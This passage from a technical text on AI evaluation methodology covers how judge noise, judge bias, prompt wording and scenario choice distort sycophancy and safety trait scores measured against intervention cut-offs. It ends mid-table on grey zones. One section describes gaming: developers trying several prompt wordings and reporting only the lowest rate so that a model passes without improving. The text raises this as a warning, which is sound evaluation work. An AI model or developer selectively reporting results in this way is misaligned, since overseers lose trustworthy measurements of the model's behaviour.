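Judge noise has a much smaller effect on an average over many items. Dalerci and colleagues had GPT-4o Mini grade 200 items ten times on each of four measures, such as whether an answer was faithful to its source. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 95% intervals for the mean scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide.

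Scores for single items varied more, with a typical SD of about 0.05. If the errors on different items are independent, the SD of an average over 200 items is 0.05 / √200, or about 0.0035, because most of the errors cancel. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives a similar example with yes-or-no verdicts. Seven of Jev's 350 decisions changed between two rounds of data collection, but its number of correct answers changed by only one.

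Even when a model's average score is stable, its rank or its position relative to a cut-off may not be. Dalerci and colleagues note that their intervals, though narrow, are about as wide as the gaps between models with neighbouring ranks, so they recommend reading the rankings as broad tiers. Similarly, if a model scores close to an intervention cut-off, its interval may include scores on both sides.

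We can estimate how much judge noise contributes in a suite like the one in the running example. Suppose that, out of 100 transcripts, the judge always scores 8 transcripts at 7 or higher, scores another 8 at 7 or higher half the time, and always scores the remaining 84 below 7 (all numbers invented). The expected elicitation rate is 12%. Each uncertain transcript adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the variance of the count, so judge noise has a total variance of 2 and an SD of 1.4 cases. If the judge graded the same transcripts again, the model would get 10 cases or fewer, and pass, about 14% of the time.

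A suite of new scenarios would have an SD of 3.25 cases, as before, which is a variance of 10.6. Judge noise makes up about a fifth of that variance, and most of the rest comes from which scenarios and conversations are in the suite. The binomial SEM therefore already includes judge noise, provided that each rollout is new and its errors are independent. A developer who adds judge noise to the SEM would count it twice.

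### Judge bias is often larger than judge noise

Dalerci and colleagues also compared three judges from different providers: GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral-Large-3. The three judges' scores for the same item had an average SD of 0.10 to 0.22, depending on the measure. This was two to four times the SD when GPT-4o Mini repeated its own grading.

The judges seemed to apply different standards. When grading faithfulness, GPT-4o Mini rejected answers unless the source explicitly stated the causal link, even if they matched the reference answer exactly. Llama 3.3 accepted answers that a reader could reasonably infer from the source. Judges using a sycophancy rubric could differ in the same way, with one counting any unearned compliment and another counting only agreement with a false claim.

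The most detailed evidence on judge bias comes from *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli's study of essay scoring. In that study, one severe judge still put 26% of Brazilian exam essays on the wrong side of a pass mark after calibration. Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting any data. Twelve models from four providers scored 977 essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, the most lenient model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored the essays 30 points above the human reference scores, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored them 189 points below, a gap of 219 points between the two models.

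Sunkavalli also broke down the total variation in scores by source:

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same topic | 56.7% |
| Differences between essay topics | 3.5% |
| Overall severity of the judge | 16.7% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular essays | 14.3% |
| Judges treating topics differently | 1.0% |
| The same judge scoring the same essay again | 7.8% |

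Differences between judges add up to 32% of the variance, about four times as much as judge noise. The judges ran at a temperature of 0.7. Lowering it to 0 removed between 38% and 100% of the noise, depending on the judge, but barely affected their severity. Averaging repeated scores would likewise make the score more stable without bringing it closer to the human score.

Correlation with human scores, a common way to choose a judge, doesn't measure how severely the judge scores. All twelve judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, with the most lenient at 0.50 and the most severe at 0.53. Subtracting 200 points from every score a judge gives wouldn't change its correlation, but many more essays would fall below the pass mark.

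At a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite failed 56% of all essays even though their reference scores were passes. It made the opposite error on 1%. Sunkavalli then used 100 essays with human scores to estimate the judge's average severity and corrected for it. This reduced false fails to 10% of essays but raised false passes to 16%, for a total of 26%. A single correction can't fix the judge's disagreements about particular essays. Some judges also appear to be more severe on good essays than on weak ones, so their average bias can differ from their bias at the cut-off. This pattern held on two of four sets of English essays and reversed on one.

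The calibration tests were exploratory, and Sunkavalli added them after registering the study. The Brazilian reference scores are another weakness, because they come from websites that mark practice essays and the dataset gives only one set of scores per essay. The English essays are a better check because two trained raters scored each one. On one set, with a pass mark of 4 out of 6, the essays that an uncalibrated judge failed but the second rater passed made up between 11% and 86% of all essays, depending on the judge. For the first rater, the figure was only 4%. So poor reference scores don't fully explain the large severity errors.

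A newer version of a judge can also be harsher or more lenient than the old one, as happened in all five version changes in the study. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5. If a developer upgrades the judge but keeps the same cut-off, a model's verdict may therefore change even though the model hasn't. Sunkavalli suggests having both versions grade the same reference essays. With 20 essays, this check had at least an 86% chance of detecting four of the five shifts. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, took about 100 essays.

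Adding more judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because they may share a bias. Rao and Callison-Burch looked at the cases in which Jev was most confident but disagreed with the human label. The language-model judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same companies tended to repeat the errors. Agreement among judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right, although some of these "errors" may reflect human conventions that the rubrics didn't state.

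### How a few false positives push a model over the limit

For a score that counts cases, we can describe a judge's errors with two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it clears. If p is the true share of rollouts that show the trait, the rate that the judge will report on average is

observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

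The first term is the real cases that the judge finds, and the second is the non-cases that it flags by mistake.

Suppose a model is sycophantic in 8% of rollouts, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.96 (invented numbers). The judge correctly flags 0.08 × 0.90 = 7.2% of rollouts and wrongly flags 0.92 × 0.04 = 3.7%. The observed rate therefore averages 10.9%, which is over the 10% limit even though the judge is right about more than 95% of rollouts.

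The false positives matter so much because non-cases are far more common than cases. Per 100 rollouts, the judge misses one in ten of the 8 cases and wrongly flags one in 25 of the 92 non-cases, which gives about 0.8 misses and 3.7 false positives.

| True rate (invented) | Average observed rate with this judge |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0% |
| 5% | 8.3% |
| 8% | 10.9% |
| 12% | 14.3% |
| 30% | 29.8% |
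| 50% | 47.0% |

With this judge, the observed rate is too high when the true rate is below about 29% and too low when it is above that. An observed rate of 10% corresponds to a true rate of 7.0%, so the developer is enforcing a stricter rule than they chose.

Over 100 rollouts, a model with a true rate of 8% would fail 53% of the time under this judge, compared with about 18% under a perfect one. More rollouts make failure under this judge more likely, because the observed rate tends to get closer to 10.9%, which is above the cut-off. Over 1,000 rollouts, the model would fail about 80% of the time, compared with about 1% under a perfect judge.

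### Correcting the observed rate

A developer who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can solve the formula for p:

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the running example, the observed rate was 12%. With the invented judge above, the corrected rate is (0.12 − 0.04) / 0.86 = 9.3%, which changes the verdict from a fail to a pass.

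*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines when this correction can be trusted. The correction divides by Youden's J, a measure of test quality that is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags cases and non-cases equally often. Dividing by a J below 1 magnifies any error in the observed rate. An SEM of 3.25 points becomes 3.8 points when J is 0.86, but it would become about 16 points if J were 0.2, making the corrected rate useless near a 10% cut-off.

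The developer must also estimate sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of human labels, and Fiedler warns that small calibration sets can make the correction unstable. In an invented example, humans label 50 transcripts as non-sycophantic and the judge flags 2 of them. The estimated specificity is 0.96, but the 95% Wilson interval for the false positive rate runs from 1.1% to 13.5%. Even if the sensitivity is exactly 0.90, the low end of that interval gives a corrected rate of 12.3%. The high end gives a negative rate, which is impossible, so the estimate would be 0%. Fifty labelled non-cases are therefore too few to tell which side of the 10% cut-off the model is on.

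Fiedler's most important warning is about reusing one calibration for several models. Human labelling is expensive, so a developer may want to measure the judge's errors once, on transcripts from an older model. This only works if the judge's error rates are the same on the new model's transcripts. As an invented example, suppose specificity was 0.96 on the old model but is 0.93 on the new one, perhaps because the new model is more polite and the judge mislabels politeness as sycophancy. If the true rate is still 8%, the observed rate will be 13.6% on average. Correcting it with the old calibration gives 11.2%, so the model fails when it should pass.

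In a real example, Fiedler used two judges to compare Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The correction with a shared calibration put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The correction made the estimate much worse, and the interval wrongly suggested that Gemma was certainly weaker. The judge was far better at grading Qwen, with a J of 0.38 compared with 0.09 for Gemma.

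Calibrating separately for each model avoided the false confidence, but the interval for the difference then ran from −64 to +53 points. Fiedler had better results with PPI++, which starts from the average of the human labels for the model under test. It then adjusts that average by comparing the judge's scores on the labelled transcripts with its scores on the rest. If the judge is poor, the method relies mainly on the human labels. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead in biology but overestimated its lead, at about 14 or 15 points.

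These judges did much worse than the invented one, whose J is 0.86, and they were checking answers to exam questions instead of grading conversations. The lesson about shared calibration still applies to trait scores, especially when a developer has retrained a model to lower them, because retraining can change the style of the model's replies and therefore the judge's error rates. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models. A developer should therefore label some transcripts from the new model before using a correction to overturn a verdict.

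### Does a borderline transcript have one right score?

Sensitivity and specificity are well defined only if every transcript either is or isn't a case. But a rubric may allow more than one reasonable score, a problem known as rating indeterminacy. If one careful reader gives a reply a 6 because it flatters the user but corrects their mistake, and another gives it a 7 because the correction comes too late, both scores may be consistent with the rubric.

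Gupta and colleagues compared 11 judge models with human labels on 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. The researchers had refined their prompts using these two models' mistakes, which probably gave them an advantage. Opus 4.1 agreed with the humans most consistently at the low (1–3) and high (7–10) ends of the scale. In a few major disagreements, one side gave a low score and the other a high one. The researchers found no systematic error in these and attributed them partly to technical transcripts and partly to different interpretations of borderline behaviour.

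This is reassuring about extreme scores but less so about a cut-off of 7, where the middle range meets the high one. The 40 transcripts are spread over 12 behaviours, an average of three or four each, which is too few to estimate a judge's sensitivity and specificity for sycophancy.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested sycophancy more directly, by measuring whether chatbots defer to beliefs they have stored about a user from earlier conversations. An LLM judge scored each response from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as a failure. Six people also compared the responses of eight models, and their ranking agreed closely with the judge's (correlation −0.884, negative because models that people ranked better had fewer failures).

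This result doesn't validate the cut-off of 3, because a judge can rank models correctly and still flag too many responses from all of them. PersistBench also counts a test item as a failure if any of three responses fails, which makes a false positive on each item more likely. With a hypothetical judge that had a specificity of 0.96 and made independent errors, a model that was never sycophantic would fail 11.5% of items. False positives can't explain most of PersistBench's actual failure rates, which ranged from 59% to 100%, but they would matter a lot for a model near a 10% cut-off.

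Human raters often disagree about exact scores as well. Rao and Callison-Burch compared each rater with the rounded average of the others on six datasets with graded scales, and the two matched in only 51% to 73% of cases. In a set of learners' essays, 47% of the human labels fell exactly halfway between two levels before rounding. If a cut-off lay between those two levels, the rounding rule would determine whether such an essay counted as a case, and a judge that chose the lower level would be marked wrong only because of that rule.

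A judge's consistency isn't a reliable guide to which transcripts are ambiguous. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared eight human raters with 17 small open-weight models on 1,600 news summaries. It measured how far each score was from what the summary's quality and the rater's severity predicted. Large deviations suggest that a summary is hard to score. Human and model estimates had a correlation of 0.37 for quality, but only 0.15 for difficulty on individual aspects, such as coherence. This evidence is indirect, since a large deviation can also come from a poor statistical fit. But it suggests that a developer who sends only the transcripts the judge scores inconsistently for human review will miss many that humans would disagree about.

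Ambiguous transcripts can leave the true rate undefined. Suppose 8 of 100 transcripts are clearly sycophantic, 87 clearly aren't, and careful readers could reasonably place the other 5 on either side of the cut-off. The rate is anywhere from 8% to 13%, depending on how the developer interprets the rubric, and a more accurate judge wouldn't narrow that range. The developer would first have to decide how the rubric applies to those five transcripts, ideally before knowing which decision lets the model pass.

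## How far do prompts and scenarios move the score?

A judge works from written instructions, and it grades conversations that depend on a system prompt, a set of scenarios and a simulated user. The developer could have written or chosen each of these differently and got a different score. Three sources of this variation are worth separating:

- The wording given to the model under test, especially its system prompt. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, gave Gemini 3.8 Flash three system prompts that all told it to put accuracy first. It was sycophantic in 10%, 14% and 24% of the same 100 scenarios.
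- The wording of the judge's instructions. As Yagubyan found, rewording them can change a judge's majority verdict even when the meaning stays the same.
- The choice of scenarios and simulated user. Gupta and colleagues had four different models play the user in conversations with a model that had instructions to grow more and more enthusiastic. Three of them brought this trait out clearly, but GPT-5 barely did.

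The system prompt can change how the model behaves, while the judge's instructions change only the grade. A developer can therefore test new judge instructions on stored transcripts, but has to run new conversations to test a different system prompt, scenario or simulated user.

### The system prompt

FIGS is a sycophancy benchmark from September 2026, with the same lead author as PersistBench. It contains 500 scenarios in which a simulated user talks to a chatbot over five messages. The user may, for example, repeat a request or cite their own experience. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 4. The failure rate is an elicitation rate with a transcript cut-off of 2, meaning that a score of 2 or more counts as a failure.

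Pulipaka and colleagues ran 100 of the sycophancy scenarios on four models with four system prompts. The baseline is a long prompt for a friendly, general-purpose assistant. The other three include an instruction to be accurate but differ in length and tone.

| System prompt | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Grok 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 45% | 29% | 56% |
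| Accuracy, 1,559 words | 10% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Accuracy, 60 words | 24% | 18% | 5% | 31% |
| Accuracy, 164 words | 14% | 21% | 7% | 25% |

Under the invented 10% rule from the running example, all four models would pass with the longest accuracy prompt, three of them at exactly 10%. With either shorter prompt, only Grok 4.6 would pass.

The shorter of the three accuracy prompts also ask for brief replies, which may explain some of the difference in scores, and each figure comes from a single run of each scenario. But GPT-5.6 Sol's scores under two of the prompts differed by 21 points, far more than the 3 to 5 points by which sycophancy rates moved when Pulipaka and colleagues reran other models with an unchanged prompt.

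An intervention cut-off therefore only makes sense alongside a system prompt. If a model will always run with the same prompt, the developer only needs to test it with that one. If customers will write their own, the developer needs to test it with a sample of plausible prompts, and the variation in scores between them is part of the measurement error.

A prompt that brings one trait below its cut-off can push another trait over its own. FIGS has a second score for failing to acknowledge what users share about their feelings and circumstances. On 100 scenarios designed to test this, the longest accuracy prompt raised Gemini's failure rate from 6% to 39%.

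### Small changes to the judge's instructions

Choi and colleagues tested much smaller changes in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*. They made three variants of each judge prompt: one with typos in five words, one with three extra line breaks, and one with synonyms for five verbs or adjectives. Seven models then graded summaries, chatbot replies and images with the original prompt and each variant, at temperature 0.

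The researchers estimated the underlying quality of each item from its scores under all four prompts. For each prompt, they then measured how much quality varied among items with the same score. If the items that get a 4 are similar under one prompt but very mixed under another, the judge is using the scale differently under the two prompts. Their measure of prompt consistency, C_V, is the standard deviation of this spread across the four prompts, divided by the average spread. They treat values below 0.1 as acceptable.

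No judge was acceptable on every criterion. For the fluency of summaries, C_V was 0.06 for GPT-4o but 0.60 for GPT-4o-mini. On the image tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a C_V of 1.0 or higher on every criterion.

Clearer instructions often made scores more consistent. When GPT-4o judged how natural chatbot replies sounded, its C_V fell from 0.28 to 0.10 with more detailed criteria, and to 0.01 when it also had to reason before scoring. But adding the reasoning step raised GPT-4o-mini's C_V on all five criteria, so a change that steadies one judge may not steady another.

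C_V doesn't translate into points on a trait score, and it can miss a uniform shift in scores, the change that matters most near a cut-off. If a typo made a judge score every transcript one point lower, transcripts that shared a score before would still share one, so C_V would be zero. But every transcript that used to get a 7 would get a 6 and stop counting as a case. A more direct test is to have the judge grade the same transcripts under several versions of its instructions and compare the elicitation rates.

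### Scenarios and simulated users

Bloom's results can depend on which models write its scenarios and play its users. Gupta and colleagues had different models write questions for a test of political bias. GPT-5's questions were mostly neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more Democratic-leaning ones than any other model. A chatbot that tends to echo its users' politics would have fewer chances to do so with GPT-5's questions.

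The enthusiasm result comes from a similar test of the rollout stage, in which only the model playing the user changed. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the scenarios and judged the transcripts. When GPT-5 played the user, the average presence score was only about 1 point higher for the instructed model than for an ordinary one, compared with about 6 points when the other three models did. A team using GPT-5 could therefore have missed a strong trait. Gupta and colleagues had the impression that GPT-5 was better at simulating coding environments, so the best model for this role may depend on the trait.

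In FIGS, Pulipaka and colleagues tested three models with three simulated users, and each model's sycophancy rate varied by only 4 to 7 points across them. The rate at which models failed to acknowledge users' feelings was much less stable. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, it was 17% with the default simulator but 42% when GPT-6 Astra played the user, partly because Astra kept returning to the feelings it had mentioned. Even for sycophancy, a test with 100 scenarios per combination of model and simulated user could miss a shift of a few points, which is enough to change a verdict near a cut-off.

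The subject of the scenarios matters too. Averaged over eight models with the baseline prompt, the sycophancy rate was 57% for scenarios about family and friends and 30% for those about science and technology. At these rates, switching a fifth of a suite's scenarios from science to family would raise the score by about 5 points. The stakes made little difference, with average rates of about 47% for trivial matters and 49% for serious ones.

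Developers can also make a suite harder through the scenarios they select. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two candidate scenarios for each place in the benchmark. If DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed only one, they kept that one. This helps the benchmark expose failures but probably raises failure rates, so a 10% cut-off would be stricter on FIGS than on a suite of ordinary conversations.

The effect of conversation length depends on the trait. In FIGS, the judge picked the chatbot's first reply as the clearest example of sycophancy in only 6% of failures. In Bloom's test of self-preferential bias, where a model favours options linked to itself, longer conversations tended to lower the rate of bias because the model had time to take back a biased answer.

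Bloom's rankings can also change with the test setup. Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models on self-preferential bias under different settings and used Kendall's W to measure how well the rankings agreed (1 means identical rankings, 0 means no agreement). W was 0.66 when they varied the number of example transcripts, but 0.38 when they varied how much reasoning the models running the test did. With only four models, a value of 0.38 could easily arise by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased in nearly every setup, which suggests that these changes affect large differences between models less than small ones.

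### What happens when the same scenario runs again

Gupta and colleagues also ran each of 50 fixed scenarios five times. Scenarios with a very high or very low average presence score gave similar results each time. Those with middling averages varied most, because small differences in the conversation could shift the model's behavior in either direction. The researchers saw the same pattern with five slightly different versions of each of ten scenarios.

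Some of this pattern is unavoidable. Variation has to shrink towards the ends of the scale, because a scenario can only average 1 or 10 if every run gets that score. But a scenario that averages 6 could get a 6 on every run, and the experiment suggests that many such scenarios get different scores from run to run.

This is a problem for a transcript cut-off of 7, which is in the upper middle of the scale. Suppose one scenario's scores average 3 with an SD of 1, another's average 6.5 with an SD of 2, and a third's average 9 with an SD of 1 (all numbers invented). If the scores are normally distributed before rounding, the scenario averaging 3 almost never counts as a case and the one averaging 9 does so 99% of the time. The one averaging 6.5 counts half the time, so the result of a single run depends on chance, even if the judge would give the same transcript the same score every time.

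In FIGS, Pulipaka and colleagues ran 100 sycophancy scenarios three times on each of three models. Each model's overall rate moved by 3 to 5 points between runs, but only 49% to 62% of the scenarios got the same verdict all three times.

The two results are compatible because changes in opposite directions mostly cancel out. If a scenario produces a failure with probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). In FIGS, pairs of runs disagreed 29% of the time, so p(1 − p) averaged 0.145. Over 100 scenarios, the number of failures has a variance of 14.5, so the failure rate has an SD of 3.8 percentage points. Pulipaka and colleagues' estimates of this SD range from 3.6 to 4.1 points, and the variation they observed was no larger.

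For models with similar sycophancy rates, the binomial formula gives an SEM of nearly 5 points. This is higher than the SEM from rerunning fixed scenarios because it also includes chance variation in which scenarios end up in the suite. By this calculation, rerunning fixed scenarios captures only about 60% of the variance.

Pulipaka and colleagues also had a language model compare pairs of conversations from the same scenario. It classed only 2% of the pairs as essentially the same conversation. It attributed 69% of the differences to the simulated user, 21% to the chatbot and the rest to both. These figures are uncertain because the model's comparisons matched the judge's verdicts only loosely. The verdict changed in 37% of the sycophancy pairs where the model reported that the chatbot had behaved differently, and in 25% of the others.

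### Generalizability theory

Classical test theory puts all random error into one term, E. Generalizability theory divides that error by source, so that a developer can see which part of the test to improve. The Stanford AIMS Lab's chapter applies it to AI evaluation. It involves five steps:

1. List the facets. A facet is a condition of measurement that could have been different, such as the scenario, the judge or the wording of a prompt.
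2. Decide which facets count as error. A system prompt that will never change in use can stay fixed. If the prompts in the test represent a wider range of possible prompts, the differences between them count as error.
3. Run a generalizability study, or G-study, which varies the facets in combination. For example, a team might run every scenario with every system prompt and have several judges grade every transcript.
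4. Estimate the variance components, which are the amounts of variance that come from each facet and from combinations of facets.
5. Use the components in a decision study, or D-study, to predict the error of other designs. This step is a calculation and needs no new data.

Combinations of facets matter because two judges can disagree about individual transcripts (a judge-by-transcript interaction) even when they are equally severe on average (no main effect of judge).

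A G-study also needs repeated rollouts of each scenario on each model, to separate a model's weakness in a particular scenario from chance variation between conversations. With only one rollout, a team can't tell which of these caused a poor score.

Generalizability theory distinguishes relative error, which affects how models rank, from absolute error, which affects their actual scores. Absolute error is the kind that matters at a cut-off, and it is the only kind added by a judge that is equally severe on every model. The theory's usual summary statistic, the generalizability coefficient, uses relative error. It also rises when the models differ more from each other, the problem Zhu identified with reliability coefficients. Near a cut-off, an error in percentage points is more useful than this coefficient.

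### Messing's decomposition of safety scores

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applied this approach to judges that grade chatbot responses as safe or unsafe. Four models each answered 36 prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate, on subjects such as hate speech and self-harm. Messing dropped three refusals, leaving 141 responses. Three judges graded each response with five versions of the instructions at three temperatures, eight times per combination. The 50,760 gradings cost about $12.

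The interaction between judge and response was the largest component, at 43.9% of the variance. The judges mostly agreed about the overall share of safe responses but disagreed about which ones were unsafe. Most of this disagreement came from a few borderline responses. Instruction wording and temperature each contributed less than 5%.

The figure for wording is a lower bound, because a language model rewrote the instructions and its versions may resemble each other more than versions by different researchers would. The percentages also depend on the statistical model. When Messing analysed the verdicts on a log-odds scale, the share of the judge–response interaction rose from 44% to 87%, although the order of the components stayed the same. Weak judges probably don't explain the large interaction, because in a separate comparison its share was higher for three frontier models (60.6%) than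 for the original judges (23.8%).

The components can then predict the error of other designs. For N responses, V wordings, M judges and r repeated gradings, and leaving out temperature, the error variance of the overall score is

I/N + W/V + IW/(NV) + IJ/(NM) + WJ/(VM) + R/(NVMr)

I is the variance between responses, W the variance between wordings and R the remaining noise. IW is the interaction between response and wording, IJ between response and judge, and WJ between wording and judge. Grading more responses reduces every term divided by N. W/V falls only with more wordings, and WJ/(VM) falls with more wordings or more judges.

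Messing estimates that doubling the number of responses would reduce the variance by 38.7%. If all the error averaged out over responses, the reduction would be 50%, so roughly a quarter of the variance must come from the two terms that don't depend on the number of responses. Using one judge instead of three would more than double the variance.

Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% but cost nine times as much. The full design, with five wordings and eight repeated gradings, would cut it by only another 3% and cost 120 times as much as one judge and one wording. Having the judge regrade the same responses is therefore a poor use of money here.

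Messing treats the choice of judge as a fixed decision, so the formula has no term for a judge's overall severity, and the error it predicts leaves out judge bias.

For developers who can't run a full study, Messing suggests a pilot with at least 30 items, three wordings and five repetitions, or about 450 gradings. The pilot uses one judge, so it can't show how much judges disagree.

### One wording or four

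Messing's percentages describe the variance of a single verdict. Most of that variance averages out over a large suite, but the variance from using one particular wording doesn't. Wording can therefore account for a tiny share of the variance in each verdict and still cause most of the error in the final score.

Suppose a developer tests a model with four versions of its system prompt, using 100 new scenarios for each (from here on, all numbers in this section are invented except Messing's). The elicitation rates are 7%, 12%, 14% and 15%, with a variance of 12.7. The sampling error at 100 rollouts is about 3 percentage points, so sampling alone would give a variance of about 9. The remaining 3.7 is the estimated variance from wording, or an SD of about 2 points.

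This estimate is rough, because even if wording had no effect, four rates would vary at least this much about a quarter of the time. The developer could get a better estimate by testing more wordings, or by running the same scenarios with each wording so that differences between scenarios cancel out.

Taking 3 points for sampling and 2 for wording, the error with n rollouts spread evenly over k wordings is

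√(900/n + 4/k)

| Design (invented) | Error from sampling | Error from wording | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 rollouts, one wording | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 400 rollouts, one wording | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 400 rollouts, 100 under each of four wordings | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Unlimited rollouts, one wording | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Splitting 400 rollouts across four wordings instead of using one reduces the error from 2.5 points to 1.8, which is lower than any number of rollouts under one wording could achieve. For a model with an average rate of 12% across all wordings, the normal formula gives a 21% chance of wrongly passing with 400 rollouts under one wording, and 13% with four wordings.

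In this example, wording accounts for less than half a percent of the variance in a single verdict, but 64% of the variance in a score based on 400 rollouts under one wording.

An average over wordings can hide a single wording that makes the model behave much worse. A developer who worries about the worst plausible prompt should also look at the rate for each wording. These rates have a larger error than the average because each comes from only 100 rollouts.

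### Why more data can make an interval more misleading

A developer who runs every rollout under one wording will usually report only the sampling error. Adding rollouts narrows the reported interval around the model's rate under that wording, which may not be close to its average over all wordings. The next table shows how often a 95% interval would contain that average.

| Rollouts under one wording (invented) | Reported error | Actual error | How often the 95% interval contains the average |
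|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 90% |
| 400 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 23% |

The same happens with any facet that the developer keeps fixed but wants to generalise over, including the judge. Messing found that ordinary 95% intervals contained the target value 80% of the time in the safety task and only 49% of the time in a task where judges rated political ideology on a scale. Intervals that accounted for the other sources of error contained it 93% of the time in both tasks.

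The problem is less serious on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Ordinary intervals for each model's average still had 93% coverage there, because prompt wording had little effect on two of the three models. Trait scores that rely on a judge are probably more like the safety and ideology tasks, since there is no answer key.

Developers can also use the variation between wordings to pass without improving the model. With 100 rollouts and one randomly chosen wording, the model with an average rate of 12% would pass about 29% of the time, by the normal formula. If the developer tries four wordings with 100 rollouts each and reports only the lowest rate, the model passes about 74% of the time. Messing simulated a developer who reports the best of ten configurations on the ideology task, which improved the score by 0.26 points on a 1–5 scale. Averaging over eight wordings with one judge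 reduced this advantage by only 12%, while averaging over five wordings and three judges reduced it by 46%. Developers can avoid this in their own tests by choosing the wordings before seeing any results and reporting the average over all of them.

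## How does a grey zone between two cut-offs work?

A grey zone replaces one cut-off with two. Scores above the upper cut-off count as positive, scores below the lower one count as negative, and scores in between are inconclusive. Doctors use grey zones for blood tests, scans and questionnaires. An AI developer could use one for the scores a judge gives to transcripts, or for the overall scores of models.

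### Why medicine added a third outcome

Researchers usually evaluate a medical test with a four-cell table that sorts patients by whether they test positive or negative and whether they have the disease according to the reference standard. They calculate sensitivity and specificity from this table, but some results don't fit in it. In *Intermediate, indeterminate, and uninterpretable diagnostic test results*, Simel, Feussner and colleagues (1987) complained that investigators either left out patients with such results or put them in a cell where they didn't belong. They proposed a six-cell table, with an extra row for results that are neither positive nor negative.

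In 1990, the epidemiologist Alvan Feinstein argued that a choice between positive and negative doesn't represent how doctors make diagnoses. Shinkins and Perera (2013), in *Diagnostic uncertainty*, credit him with calling for an approach that explicitly recognises uncertainty. In practice, many diagnoses are "present", "uncertain" or "absent", and an uncertain doctor can order another test instead of guessing.

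Guessing can do harm. Landsheer (2018), in *The Clinical Relevance of Methods for Handling Inconclusive Medical Test Results*, gives the example of PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer. PSA testing reduced deaths, but it also led doctors to diagnose and treat men who didn't need treatment. Landsheer argues that doctors could avoid some of this harm by counting a range of PSA scores as uncertain.

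Simel's group distinguished three kinds of result that are neither positive nor negative, and Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues, in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, give their definitions. Each has a counterpart in trait scoring:

- An uninterpretable result comes from a test that didn't work, such as a contaminated sample. A rollout that crashes halfway is similar.
- An intermediate result makes the disease more likely than a negative result does, but less likely than a positive one. A judge's score of 6 might do the same for sycophancy.
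- An indeterminate result leaves the probability of disease where it was before the test.

Uninterpretable results don't belong in a grey zone. If a rollout crashes for reasons unrelated to the model's behaviour, the developer can run it again. But if a judge refuses to grade the most disturbing conversations, the ungraded ones will include unusually many that show the trait, and leaving them out would make the model look better than it is.

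### Why the zone remains when measurement is perfect

A grey zone comes from the overlap between the scores of cases and non-cases. For example, some healthy people naturally have more of a blood marker than some sick people do. Even with perfect measurement, a level common in both groups would not show whether a person was sick.

Coste and Pouchot (2003), in *A grey zone for quantitative diagnostic and screening tests*, showed that the width of the zone depends on how far apart the two groups' average scores are, how much scores vary within each group, and how many wrong verdicts the user will tolerate. The variation within each group comes partly from measurement error and partly from real differences between people.

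Repeating the test therefore has limited value. Shinkins and colleagues expect a valid inconclusive result to be inconclusive again, apart from random error and changes in the patient. Suppose a chatbot praises a user's weak business plan but also lists its flaws, and the judge gives the transcript a 6 every time. The judge's scores have no noise, but if careful human readers count half of such transcripts as sycophantic, we can't tell from a 6 whether this one is.

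This differs from uncertainty that comes from the SEM, for which evaluators use a confidence band around a single cut-off.

### Two-graph ROC

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis calculates a test's sensitivity and specificity at every possible cut-off. *A modified ROC analysis for the selection of cutoff values* (Greiner, 1995) used it to define a grey zone for an antibody test, with blood samples from 50 dogs that had a *Borrelia* infection and 44 that didn't. Its method, two-graph ROC, plots sensitivity and specificity as separate curves against the cut-off.

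The user chooses a target for sensitivity and specificity, usually 95% or 90%. If the target is 95% and high scores indicate disease, the lower cut-off is the highest one that gives 95% sensitivity, so only 5% of cases score below it. The upper cut-off is the lowest one that gives 95% specificity, so only 5% of non-cases score above it. Scores between the two cut-offs are treated as undecided.

The share of scores in the grey zone depends mainly on how well the test separates the groups. The next table applies when scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same SD. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a random case scores higher than a random non-case.

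| Distance between the group averages | AUC | Undecided with 95% targets | Undecided with 90% targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 SD | 0.76 | 69% | 51% |
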